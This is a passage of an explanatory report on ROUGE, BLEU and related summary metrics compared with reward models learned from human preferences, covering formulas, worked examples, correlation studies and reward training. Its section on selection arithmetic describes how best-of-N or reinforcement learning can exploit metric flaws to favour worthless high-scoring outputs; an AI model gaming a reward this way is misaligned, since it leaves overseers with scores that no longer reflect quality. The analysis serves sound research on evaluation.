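# ROUGE and other automatic summary metrics compared with rewards learned from human preferences

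## What ROUGE counts and what a learned reward predicts

ROUGE is a family of scores for machine-written summaries. It measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with another summary of the same text, usually one that a person wrote. Chin-Yew Lin introduced it in 2004, and for two decades researchers on automatic summarization reported it as their standard result. From the mid-2010s they also trained systems to increase it. A reward learned from human preferences is the output of a neural network trained to predict how people rate summaries or choose between them. Researchers then train a summarization system to increase that output. Several experiments between 2019 and 2021 compared the two approaches, and people preferred the summaries from systems trained on the learned reward. Later work found settings in which counting overlap does about as well as a large learned model, so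 how the two compare depends a good deal on what the score is used for and what information is available to it.

### Extractive and abstractive summaries, and two datasets

An extractive summarizer copies passages, usually whole sentences, from the source text. An abstractive one writes its own sentences and may use words that the source does not contain. See, Liu and Manning point out in *Get To The Point* (2017) that extraction is easier because copied sentences are already grammatical and mostly accurate. But extractive systems cannot paraphrase or generalize, and most of the relevant work concerns abstractive systems built on neural networks.

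Such networks need many examples, and the largest early supply came from a project with another purpose. For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail to test whether a machine could answer questions about a text. Both websites printed a few bullet points, or "highlights", with each story. The researchers blanked out a name in a bullet point and had the machine fill it in. A year later, in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) restored the bullet points to their original order and treated them as a summary of the article. That gave them roughly 287,000 training pairs, with articles averaging 766 words and summaries averaging 53 words in just under four sentences. In this dataset, called CNN/DailyMail,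 the highlights are each article's only reference summary, the human-written text against which a program compares a candidate summary.

The other recurring dataset comes from Reddit, where people who write a long post often add a short version labeled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), which serves as the reference summary. In the OpenAI study *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) filtered about three million such posts down to 123,169. They kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow, and only those whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that length would have less effect on judgments of quality.

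They avoided the news data because simple copying does very well on it. News writers put the main facts at the top, so a system can score well by copying the opening sentences, without learning anything. In the experiments of See and colleagues, the first three sentences of the article scored 40.3 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE, while their best abstractive model scored 39.5.

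### How ROUGE and BLEU count

Lin's ROUGE-N counts n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words:

$$\text{ROUGE-}N=\frac{\sum_{S\in\text{references}}\;\sum_{g\in S}\text{Count}_{\text{match}}(g)}{\sum_{S\in\text{references}}\;\sum_{g\in S}\text{Count}(g)}$$

*g* runs over the distinct n-grams of length *N* in a reference *S*. Count(*g*) is how often *g* occurs in the reference, and the matched count is the smaller of its counts in the reference and the candidate, so a candidate gains nothing by repeating an n-gram more often than the reference does. With one reference, as in CNN/DailyMail, the outer sum has a single term.

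The denominator belongs to the reference, which makes this a recall: the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate recovers. Dividing the same matches by the number of n-grams in the candidate gives the precision. The F-score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{R+\beta^2 P}\qquad\text{and, with }\beta=1,\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS) instead of word sequences of a fixed length *n*. The LCS is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has *m* words and the candidate has *k*, recall is the length of the LCS divided by *m*, precision is that length divided by *k*, and the F-score is computed from the two as before.

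If the reference is "the company cut 200 jobs in May" and the candidate is "the company cut 200 jobs in June", they share six of their seven words, so ROUGE-1 is 6/7, or 0.86. Five of their six two-word sequences match (all but "in May" and "in June"), so ROUGE-2 is 5/6, or 0.83. Their longest common subsequence, "the company cut 200 jobs in", has six words, so ROUGE-L is also 6/7. Recall, precision and F₁ are equal because the sentences have the same length. The candidate gets the month wrong, but ROUGE counts this error only as one unmatched word.

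Making a candidate longer can lower its precision without changing its recall. Suppose the candidate were extended to "the company cut 200 jobs in June and the chief executive resigned". It still recovers six of the reference's seven words, so its ROUGE-1 recall stays at 0.86. None of the five added words has a match, since the reference's only "the" is already matched, so precision falls to 6/12 and F₁ drops to 0.63. Nallapati and colleagues chose F₁ because recall with no length limit favours long summaries. Earlier work had mostly reported recall up to a fixed limit, but the limit varied between datasets, which made results hard to compare. Most later papers on CNN/DailyMail also report F₁, usually multiplied by 100.

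BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in 2002 for machine translation, takes the geometric mean of the candidate's n-gram precisions for lengths one to four. It also gives no credit for excess repetition. Precision alone would reward very short outputs, so BLEU multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, exp(1 − *r*/*c*), when the candidate length *c* is less than the reference length *r*.

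### Two jobs for one number

Researchers designed both scores to evaluate finished systems. A team runs its summarizer over thousands of test articles, averages the scores and compares the average with another system's. A score can be wrong about many individual texts and still be useful for this comparison, provided its errors fall evenly on all systems. Papineni and colleagues wrote in a footnote that BLEU needs to match human judgment only when averaged over a test corpus. Their example was a system that produces the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" when every reference happens to have "economy of East Asia". The system loses points it deserves, but its competitors also lose deserved points on other sentences, and the effect cancels out when several translators supply the references.

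The other job is to serve as the reward in training, the number that the procedure tries to make larger.

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make highly scored outputs more likely. For summarization, the program is a language model, called the policy, which generates a summary token by token. A scoring function returns one reward when the summary is complete. The training algorithm (PPO, or proximal policy optimization, in Stiennon and colleagues' work) then raises the probability of the tokens in summaries that scored higher than expected and lowers it for those that scored lower. Ordinary supervised training instead teaches the model to predict each next word of the reference, and its objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym. Reinforcement learning normally starts from the supervised model, and Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty for moving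 too far from it. Their full reward is *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)], where *x* is the post, *y* the summary, *r* the score, π the policy in training and π₀ the supervised model. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the supervised model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The scoring function can be anything that returns a number, including ROUGE or a neural network.

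A score must therefore meet a stricter requirement in training than in evaluation. The policy chooses the summary but not the article, so the score has to distinguish between summaries of the same article. A score that gave every summary of a football report 0.5 and every summary of a court report 0.3 would vary across a dataset but teach the policy nothing. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a recent training algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm rescales each answer's reward relative to the others in the group, which cancels whatever the rewards have in common. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train language models with BLEU as the reward.

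Scoring errors cancel out less readily in training than in evaluation. An evaluator averages scores over existing summaries, whereas a policy in training moves towards whichever summaries score highest, including those that score highly by mistake.

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) made a similar distinction in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. In their view, an evaluation metric should rank summaries correctly at every level of quality and work on many kinds of text, while a reward can be specific to one task and mainly needs to distinguish the best summaries from mediocre and bad ones. They argued that ROUGE is reliable for ranking systems but poor at distinguishing between summaries of the same article. Testing such a claim requires two different measures of how well a score agrees with human opinion.

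### Measuring how well a score follows human judgment

Suppose *K* systems each summarize the same *M* documents. Write *x* for the metric's score and *z* for the human rating of system *i*'s summary of document *j*. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give the two standard definitions:

$$r_{\text{sys}}=\text{Corr}\left\{\left(\frac1M\sum_{j}x_i^j,\;\frac1M\sum_{j}z_i^j\right)\right\}_{i=1}^{K}\qquad r_{\text{sum}}=\frac1M\sum_{j}\text{Corr}\left\{\left(x_i^j,\,z_i^j\right)\right\}_{i=1}^{K}$$

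System-level correlation averages each system's metric scores and human ratings over all documents, then correlates these averages across systems. It shows whether the metric ranks systems as people do. Summary-level correlation correlates the metric scores with the human ratings within each document, then averages the correlations over documents. One widely used set of human ratings covers 16 systems and 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, so its system-level figure is computed from 16 points and its summary-level figure is the mean of 100 correlations.

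The two can differ completely. This invented example has three systems and two documents, and both scores are on a scale of 1 to 5.

| | Document 1: people | Document 1: metric | Document 2: people | Document 2: metric | Average: people | Average: metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| System B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| System C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The averages match exactly, so the system-level correlation is 1. The Pearson correlations within the documents are −0.5 and 0.5, which average to a summary-level correlation of 0. The metric would work well for choosing a system, but using it as a reward on Document 1 would steer the policy away from the summary that people liked most, because the metric ranks that summary last.

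"Corr" can stand for any of three coefficients, all of which run from −1 to 1. Pearson's is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It measures how close the points are to a straight line, and *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) describes it as the popular choice at the system level. Spearman's is Pearson's coefficient computed on the scores' ranks, so it depends only on their order. If people rate three summaries 1, 2 and 3 and a metric gives them 10, 20 and 90, Spearman's coefficient is 1 and Pearson's is 0.92. Kendall's is the number of pairs of summaries that both scores put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Variants of Kendall's differ in how they treat ties.

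Terms vary between papers. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) calls the within-document measure "sample-level" and uses "summary-level" for a third quantity, a single correlation computed over all summaries of all documents. This pooled correlation reflects both differences between articles and differences between summaries of the same article. It can be high merely because some articles are easy to summarize and receive high scores from both people and the metric, which doesn't help a policy choose among summaries of one article. In this report, "summary-level" means the within-document measure unless a source defines it differently. That measure averages correlation coefficients across documents, and Deutsch and colleagues note that such coefficients cannot strictly be averaged, though doing so is standard practice in the field.

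When people choose between two texts instead of rating each one, the natural measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs in which the metric gives the higher score to the text the person preferred. Random guessing would score 50%. If both the metric and the people rank every pair without ties, Kendall's τ equals 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the agreement rate. On Document 1 above, the metric and the people agree on one of three pairs, so the agreement rate is 33% and τ is −0.33. An agreement rate of 75% corresponds to a τ of 0.5, so when studies report different measures, the same result can look respectable as a percentage and modest as a correlation. The realistic ceiling for agreement is below 100% because people disagree with one another about which of two summaries is better.

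### Fitting a reward model to human choices

A reward model turns such choices into a score. Stiennon and colleagues showed hired labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and had them pick the better one, meaning the one that conveyed the post more faithfully to someone who would read only the summary. They then took a language model that had already learned to summarize, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it on the labelers' picks. If *y₊* is the summary that the labeler chose for post *x*, and *y₋* is the one the labeler passed over, the loss to minimize is

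$$\text{loss}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{+})-r(x,y_{-})\big)\right],\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The function σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If the model gives both summaries the same score, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the labeler's choice, and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the chosen summary 2 points higher, the predicted probability of that choice rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores the chosen summary 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to make confident mistakes rare. The first summary's score minus the second's is the model's estimate of the log odds that a labeler would prefer the first.

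The loss depends only on differences between the scores of summaries of the same post. Adding 10 to the score of every summary of one post would leave it unchanged, so the comparisons alone do not fix the zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set it afterwards by shifting the scores so that the reference summaries average 0. The method therefore trains the model on exactly the task it will perform in reinforcement learning, telling apart summaries of the same text, whereas ROUGE is not fitted to that task.

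A reward can also be learned from ratings of individual summaries. Böhm and colleagues used existing ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. The five summaries of an article make ten pairs. When the average ratings in a pair differed, they treated the higher-rated summary as the preferred one and applied the same loss, written in a slightly different form. They also tried regression, training the network to predict the rating itself with a squared-error loss.

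### Which scores need a reference, and which learn from people

ROUGE compares a candidate with a reference and does not use the source article. The reward models of Böhm and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues use the source and the candidate but no reference. In the job-cuts example, ROUGE could detect the wrong month only as a mismatch with the reference. A reward model would have to detect it from the article, and would do so only if its training had made it sensitive to such errors.

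Scores can be classified by whether they need a reference summary and whether they were trained on human judgments. These two properties are independent, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Not trained on human judgments | Trained on human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs a reference** | ROUGE, BLEU, BERTScore | BLEURT |
| **Needs no reference** | Simple comparisons of the summary with its source, such as ROUGE computed against the article | The summary reward models of Böhm and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues |

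BERTScore is a learned metric in the sense that a trained model computes it, but it is grouped with ROUGE here because it uses no human judgments of summaries. It uses BERT, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, to represent each word in its context as a vector, and it matches words in the candidate summary to words in the reference by the similarity of their vectors. "Slashed" can therefore get credit for matching "cut".

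BLEURT, which Google researchers published in 2020, learned from human ratings, but it takes both a reference and a candidate as input and cannot produce a score without the reference. Writers sometimes wrongly group it with the reference-free scores because it learned from human ratings.

An experiment that replaces ROUGE with a summary reward model makes two changes at once. It introduces human judgments, and it scores summaries against the source text instead of a reference. If people then prefer the new summaries, we can't tell from that result alone how much of the gain came from the judgments and how much from no longer depending on a single reference, which in CNN/DailyMail is a handful of bullet points from a news site.

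## What follows from the way overlap is counted

Anyone can learn much about overlap scores from the formulas alone by writing a summary, calculating its score by hand and checking whether the score makes sense. The table gives F₁ scores for six rewrites of the job-cuts sentence, with "the company cut 200 jobs in May" as the reference summary.

| Candidate | Verdict | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
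|---|---|---|---|---|
| two hundred staff were laid off last spring | correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 jobs cut the company in May | nonsense | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| the firm cut 200 jobs in May | correct | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| the company cut 900 jobs in May | wrong number | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| the company never cut 200 jobs in May | opposite meaning | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| the company cut 200 jobs in May after heavy losses | invented cause | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

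### Paraphrase and word order

The "laid off" sentence scores 0 because it shares no word with the reference. Stemming, which strips word endings so that "kill" matches "killed", would not change that. Ganesan (2018), in *ROUGE 2.0*, gives a milder case, in which ROUGE-1 treats "display" in the reference and "screen" in the system's summary as unrelated words. Real summaries of the same article share names and function words, so rewording usually lowers a score without reducing it to zero. Systems that reword still lose points, while a system that copies the article's phrasing avoids the loss wherever the reference writer copied it too.

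The scrambled sentence has exactly the reference's words, so its ROUGE-1 is perfect even though the meaning has changed from the company cutting jobs to jobs cutting the company. Three of the six pairs of adjacent words appear in both sentences ("200 jobs", "the company", "in May"), so ROUGE-2 is 3/6. The longest common subsequence has four words, such as "the company in May", so ROUGE-L is 4/7.

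Lin discussed this problem in *ROUGE*, the paper that introduced these scores. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", then "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5, which Lin offered as an argument for ROUGE-L. But ROUGE-L also gives 0.5 to "the gunman police killed", because a common subsequence can include "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both.

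Whether ROUGE detects reordering depends on the size of the pieces that move. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson, 2026) swapped neighbouring words at regular intervals in machine-made summaries of British companies' annual reports, then checked whether each metric scored the original above the damaged copy. ROUGE-1 never scored the original higher, ROUGE-2 always did, and ROUGE-L did in 98% of cases. Moving a whole sentence has less effect because it breaks only the word pairs at the sentence's edges. In a test on machine-written summaries of books, *SNaC* (2022) found that neither shuffling nor repetition lowered ROUGE, though both made the summaries incoherent. BERTScore did not detect these errors either. The same test included fake summaries that strung together the names in a real summary and the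 most common word pairs from the whole test set, and these got about the same ROUGE scores as the real ones.

### Wrong facts

Replacing "company" with "firm" is harmless and replacing "200" with "900" is a serious error, but the two sentences get identical scores on all three measures because each has one unmatched word. A wrong name has the same effect as a wrong number. Drawing on a 2006 critique by Callison-Burch and colleagues, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) describe the same limitation of BLEU in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*. BLEU doesn't measure whether the unmatched part of a translation contains a mistake that changes the whole meaning.

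A negated sentence can score even higher than a correct rewording. Inserting "never" leaves all seven reference words matched and lowers precision only slightly, so the sentence with the opposite meaning scores 0.93, while the accurate "firm" version scores 0.86. *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2019) lists this as one of three basic failings of ROUGE and BLEU. The other two are low scores for paraphrases and high scores for scrambled text.

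An invented detail lowers the score as much as a true one that the reference omits. If the article did report that the cuts came "at two factories", adding those three words would give the same 0.82 as adding the invented "after heavy losses". In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward* (2020), summaries that annotators marked as containing hallucinations even tended to score slightly higher on ROUGE than the others. The paper connects this with the human writers' habit of adding background knowledge that is not in the article.

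ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L still detect factual errors poorly when the summary is compared with the article instead of the reference. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) inserted one to three factual errors into reference summaries and computed ROUGE against the source. On CNN/DailyMail, wrong names and other entities lowered ROUGE-1 only from 14.3 to 13.8, while a summary of an unrelated article scored 5.9. Other kinds of error left it at 14.4, and on one-sentence BBC summaries they raised it from 10.6 to 10.9. An article is long, so a wrong word often appears somewhere in it and counts as a match. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-3 did fall as errors accumulated, though only slightly, because a wrong word counts for them only if the words next to it match too.

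### Dependence on one reference

If the newspaper's highlight had been "two hundred staff were laid off last spring", every other sentence in the table would have scored 0, including an exact copy of the original reference. This example is artificial, but human summaries do differ a lot. *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored human-written summaries against other people's summaries of the same text. The average ROUGE-L was between 25 and 29 out of 100 on three datasets. On a set of 100 news articles with eleven human summaries each, the best and worst human summaries of an article differed by about 35 ROUGE-1 points on average.

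The choice of reference also changes which system ranks highest. Casola and colleagues repeatedly drew one reference per document at random and ranked the systems by ROUGE. The rankings from different draws agreed only very weakly to moderately, and some pairs were negatively correlated.

### Length

F₁ can be rewritten in a way that shows how length enters. If a candidate of *k* words has *c* matches with a reference of *m* words, then

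$$F_1=\frac{2c}{m+k}$$

Adding a word to a summary raises its expected F₁ whenever the word's chance of adding a match is greater than half the current F₁. For a summary at 0.40, roughly what good CNN/DailyMail systems get, that threshold is 20%. Words like "the" and the name of the story's main character can easily exceed it as long as the reference still has unmatched copies. As the summary grows, those copies run out, and further words start to lower the expected F₁.

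In *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) found this curve on CNN/DailyMail when they ran several summarizers at different output lengths. ROUGE F₁ climbed steeply up to about 100 words, then declined slowly. The 16 systems they re-examined wrote 43 to 85 words on average, all within the range where F₁ was still rising. Over that range, even sentences picked at random from the article went from 24.5 to 29.6 on ROUGE-1. Nallapati and colleagues had adopted F₁ so that long summaries would not have an advantage, but longer summaries still have one at the lengths these systems produce.

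Sun and colleagues proposed dividing a system's score by the score of random sentences of the same average length. This reverses one well-known result. The first three sentences of an article beat the best model of See and colleagues on plain ROUGE-1 (40.1 to 39.2 in this re-test), but they are also longer, at 85 words to the model's 62. After the correction, the model leads 1.40 to 1.35.

Some of the length effect is justified, because a longer summary can tell the reader more, and raters in Sun and colleagues' study judged longer summaries more informative. In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) separated the effect of length from that of added information by randomly reassigning summaries to the wrong articles, so that extra length could no longer add relevant content. When CNN/DailyMail summaries were paired with the right articles, a ten-percentile increase in length was associated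 with a gain of 0.72 ROUGE-1 points. With the wrong articles, the gain was still 0.46 points, while the same increase in length was associated with a 0.42-point drop in BERTScore.

### Which scores are attainable

In *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, Schluter (2017) proved that choosing the sentences of a document that maximize ROUGE within a length limit is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof starts from a network problem already known to be hard. In a network where every point has three neighbours, the problem is to choose *k* points that, together with their neighbours, cover as much of the network as possible. Each point is turned into a four-word "sentence" naming it and its neighbours, and the reference summary lists all the points. The ROUGE-1 of an extract of *k* sentences is then the share of points it names,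 so finding the best extract would also solve the network problem. This hardness matters little in practice, since a simple method that keeps adding the best remaining sentence did about as well as an exact solver on all three of Schluter's datasets.

With full access to the reference summaries, these searches found extracts that scored at most about 50 on ROUGE-1 for a standard set of news stories from 2004, 64 for Wikipedia articles and 84 for judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. An extractive system therefore could not score 60 on the news stories, while a score of 60 on the court judgments would be unimpressive.

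Human summaries score far below the news ceiling. Scored against the other three references, a human summary got 39.9 on ROUGE-1 and 9.4 on ROUGE-2, while the best extracts reached 19.6 on ROUGE-2. An optimizer therefore has plenty of room to exceed the human score without writing better summaries than people do.

Part of the gap arises because Schluter averaged the scores across references. Under a length limit, no summary can then reach 100 unless all the references contain the same n-grams. Even an exact copy of one of the four references would get only about 55 on ROUGE-1. Lin instead leaves out each reference in turn, takes the best match among the rest, and averages the results. The same copy would then score at least 85.

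### The arithmetic of selection

How much does a flawed score help when a program uses it to choose? The simplest case is best-of-N, in which a model writes *N* summaries of one article and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Let the score *S* and the true quality *Q* be jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let *r* be their correlation. A summary with score *s* then has an expected quality of *rs*, so the expected quality of the winner is

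$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{best}}]=r\,m_N,\qquad m_N=\mathbb{E}[\max(S_1,\dots,S_N)]$$

For *N* = 8, *m* is about 1.42. A correlation of *r* = 0.3, close to what Böhm and colleagues measured for ROUGE on individual news summaries, gives a gain of about 0.43 standard deviations of quality. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 0.71. So even a weak score is worth using for selection. But because *m* grows slowly with *N*, it takes many more samples to make up for a weaker score. With *r* = 0.3, matching the gain from eight summaries at *r* = 0.5 would take about 70.

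The relevant correlation is the one among the summaries being compared. Böhm and colleagues' figure comes from summaries by four different systems and a human writer. Eight samples from a single model probably differ less in quality, so the correlation among them could well be lower.

In the model, the relation between score and quality is also the same straight line at every score. If *r* is positive, the model therefore predicts that more selection always raises quality, though by smaller and smaller amounts. Some later experiments find that quality falls as a score keeps rising. In those cases, the relation must have changed among the highest-scoring texts.

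A metric can correlate well with human judgments and still fail when outputs are optimized against it. Suppose that one output in a thousand is worthless but gets a top score, like the lists of names and common word pairs in *SNaC*. Such outputs would barely affect a correlation measured on ordinary samples. Best-of-8 sampling would pick one of them less than 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 would do so 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning could produce them even more often, because it makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. The same is true of a learned reward, whose errors are harder to list in advance.

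### What counting has in its favour

As Papineni and colleagues argued for BLEU, errors on single texts can cancel out over a large test set with several references. If the errors on different documents are independent, the error in a system's average score over 10,000 documents is a hundredth of the error on a single document. But a system that writes longer summaries, or copies more of the article's wording, keeps its scoring advantage no matter how large the test set is.

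The other advantage is that overlap counting gives no credit for fluency or confidence in themselves. An invented sentence gets credit only for the words it happens to share with the reference. Zmandar and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing words in their summaries with words BERT predicted for the same position. The altered summaries usually read smoothly but no longer said quite the same thing. The ROUGE variants scored the original higher in 98 to 99% of cases, BERTScore in 67%, and BLEURT, which was trained on human ratings, in 57%, not far above chance.

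That test is somewhat biased toward ROUGE. The references in this dataset are passages copied whole from the annual reports, and the summarizer copies passages too, so replacing almost any word, even with a good synonym, breaks an exact match. BERTScore also had the harder task because a model of the same family had chosen the replacements. But other tests have found gaps in model-based metrics too. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted errors in texts and found, among other failures, that BERTScore handled truncated summaries badly.

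## How closely overlap scores follow human ratings

The job-cuts sentences show how ROUGE can go wrong, but not how often its errors change the evaluation of real summaries. To find out, researchers correlate ROUGE scores with human ratings. The correlations they report range from 0.99 to below zero, mostly because they compared different things.

### The early evaluation campaigns

The evidence for ROUGE comes from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly evaluation sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Research teams ran their summarizers on the same news stories, and human assessors judged the output. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on that scale would take more than 3,000 hours, so an automatic metric could save a lot of labor.

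Lin took the ratings from 2001 to 2003 and correlated each system's average ROUGE score with its average human score. These are the Pearson correlations with one reference summary and no stemming:

| Task | Systems | Summaries judged per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One article, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
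| One article, 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 624 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The single-article results are very good, and those for 2002 are nearly perfect. Lin suspected that the multi-article results were lower and less stable because the assessors had judged so few summaries per system. The small number of systems adds uncertainty. With 14 systems, a correlation below 0.53 can't be distinguished from zero at the 5% level, and the 2001 multi-article figures for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are below that threshold. ROUGE-2's correlation of 0.84, measured on 12 systems, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.95 by the standard approximation.

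Small choices in preparing the text also mattered. When Lin removed function words such as "the" and "of" before counting, ROUGE-1's correlation with human ratings on the 2001 multi-article task rose from 0.48 to 0.86. On the ten-word summaries, the same step lowered it from 0.96 to 0.90.

Assessors in these studies scored "coverage" by going through a reference summary piece by piece and estimating how much of it the candidate expressed. Coverage is therefore a recall against a reference, much like ROUGE, except that a person decided what counted as a match. A correlation of 0.99 shows that ROUGE could replace this manual procedure for ranking those systems, but it doesn't show whether readers would have liked the summaries. *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* (2016) nonetheless traces ROUGE's wide adoption to the DUC correlations.

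### Machine summaries that matched people on ROUGE

From 2005 to 2007, DUC assessors used a rating that did not compare answers with a reference summary. Each year had 45 to 50 questions. For each question, a system received 25 to 50 news articles and wrote an answer of at most 250 words. An assessor read all the answers to a question, including four written by people, and scored each from 1 to 5 for "responsiveness", the amount of information that helped answer the question.

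Conroy and Dang (2008), in *Mind the Gap*, found that ROUGE still ranked automatic systems well. Among these systems alone, the best ROUGE variant each year had a typical correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with responsiveness. In 2006 the assessors also gave an overall score that took readability into account, and the best variant's correlation with that score was 0.85.

This pattern did not hold for the human writers. The top systems matched them on ROUGE, to within statistical error, but every system was significantly worse on responsiveness. Favouritism explains part of this gap, because the assessors had written some of the human summaries and scored their own higher. In 2007 they gave their own summaries an average of 4.87 and other people's 4.65. That can't explain much of the gap, since the machine summaries averaged below 3.

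Incomplete final sentences explain a little more of it. Seventeen of the 2007 systems cut off their last sentence at the word limit, and 15 ended with a complete one. The systems with complete endings scored 2.79 on responsiveness, against 2.46 for the others. The two groups' ROUGE-2 scores, 0.098 and 0.092, were not significantly different. The assessors had instructions to consider language only where it interfered with information, but an incomplete ending evidently lowered their ratings by more than the loss of a few words would.

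A metric can have a correlation above 0.9 with human ratings across systems and still be wrong about the most important comparison in the data, the one between machines and people. The correlation measures how well the scores rank the machines, but a machine and a person with equal scores may not be equally good. A team that relied on ROUGE in 2007 could have concluded that the task was nearly solved.

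### Which ROUGE, and which human rating

"ROUGE" also refers to many versions of a metric, though most papers make it sound like one. Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, counted 192 versions by combining eight ways of matching words, with or without stemming, with or without function words, scored by precision, recall or F-score, and summarized over documents by mean or median. On data from DUC 2004, their system-level correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.293 to 0.786. BLEU, a machine translation metric that most summarization researchers had not used, reached 0.797.

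Ordinary ROUGE-1 recall, with no stemming and with function words kept, reached only 0.470. Switching from recall to precision, with everything else the same, raised it to 0.720.

One reason for the change is that Graham used a different human score. Coverage stays the same even if a summary's statements are put in scrambled or reverse order, so Graham averaged it with the assessors' marks for seven aspects of linguistic quality. Separating coverage from linguistic quality shows how much the choice of human score matters. Both ROUGE-2 rows below use stemming and leave out function words.

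| Score | Coverage only | Linguistic quality only | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.944 | 0.642 | 0.797 |
| ROUGE-2 precision | 0.878 | 0.660 | 0.786 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 0.908 | 0.575 | 0.737 |

The columns use the same summaries and metrics. BLEU's agreement with human ratings is excellent for how much of the reference a system covers, but moderate for how well the system writes. Recall beats precision on coverage but loses to it on writing quality, which gives some support to Graham's suspicion that testing metrics against coverage alone had favoured recall.

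I would not put much weight on the exact winner.

When 193 scores are compared on one dataset, the top one ranks first partly by luck. In Graham's significance tests, about 80 of the ROUGE versions were not reliably worse than any other score. But the versions other researchers had been using were reliably worse than the best ones, and this affected published results. When Graham used the best ROUGE version to re-score 12 summarizers from an earlier comparison, the fourth-place system moved to first and the second-place system dropped to seventh.

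### Neural systems on news articles

The data from DUC and its 2008 successor, the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), come from systems that predate neural summarization. Two projects in 2020 each collected new ratings for neural systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, and they reached rather different conclusions about ROUGE.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* covered 25 systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive. The researchers broke each reference summary into short facts, about ten on average, and four crowd workers marked which of them a reader could infer from a system's summary. One reference about a football match had 13 facts, including "Bayern Munich won 6-1" and "Thomas Muller passed Mario Gomez in goals". The summary by BART, a neural model, conveyed seven of them. A system's human score is the average share of facts its summaries conveyed.

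On this measure, ROUGE-2 followed the human scores significantly better than seven other metrics did, both for the abstractive systems and for all 25 systems together. For the extractive systems, no metric was significantly best. A metric's performance on one dataset did not reliably predict its performance on another. MoverScore, which compares word vectors from neural networks, and JS-2, which compares how often word pairs occur in the two texts, had been the best metrics on the TAC data, but their correlations on the extractive systems were around 0.1 or lower.

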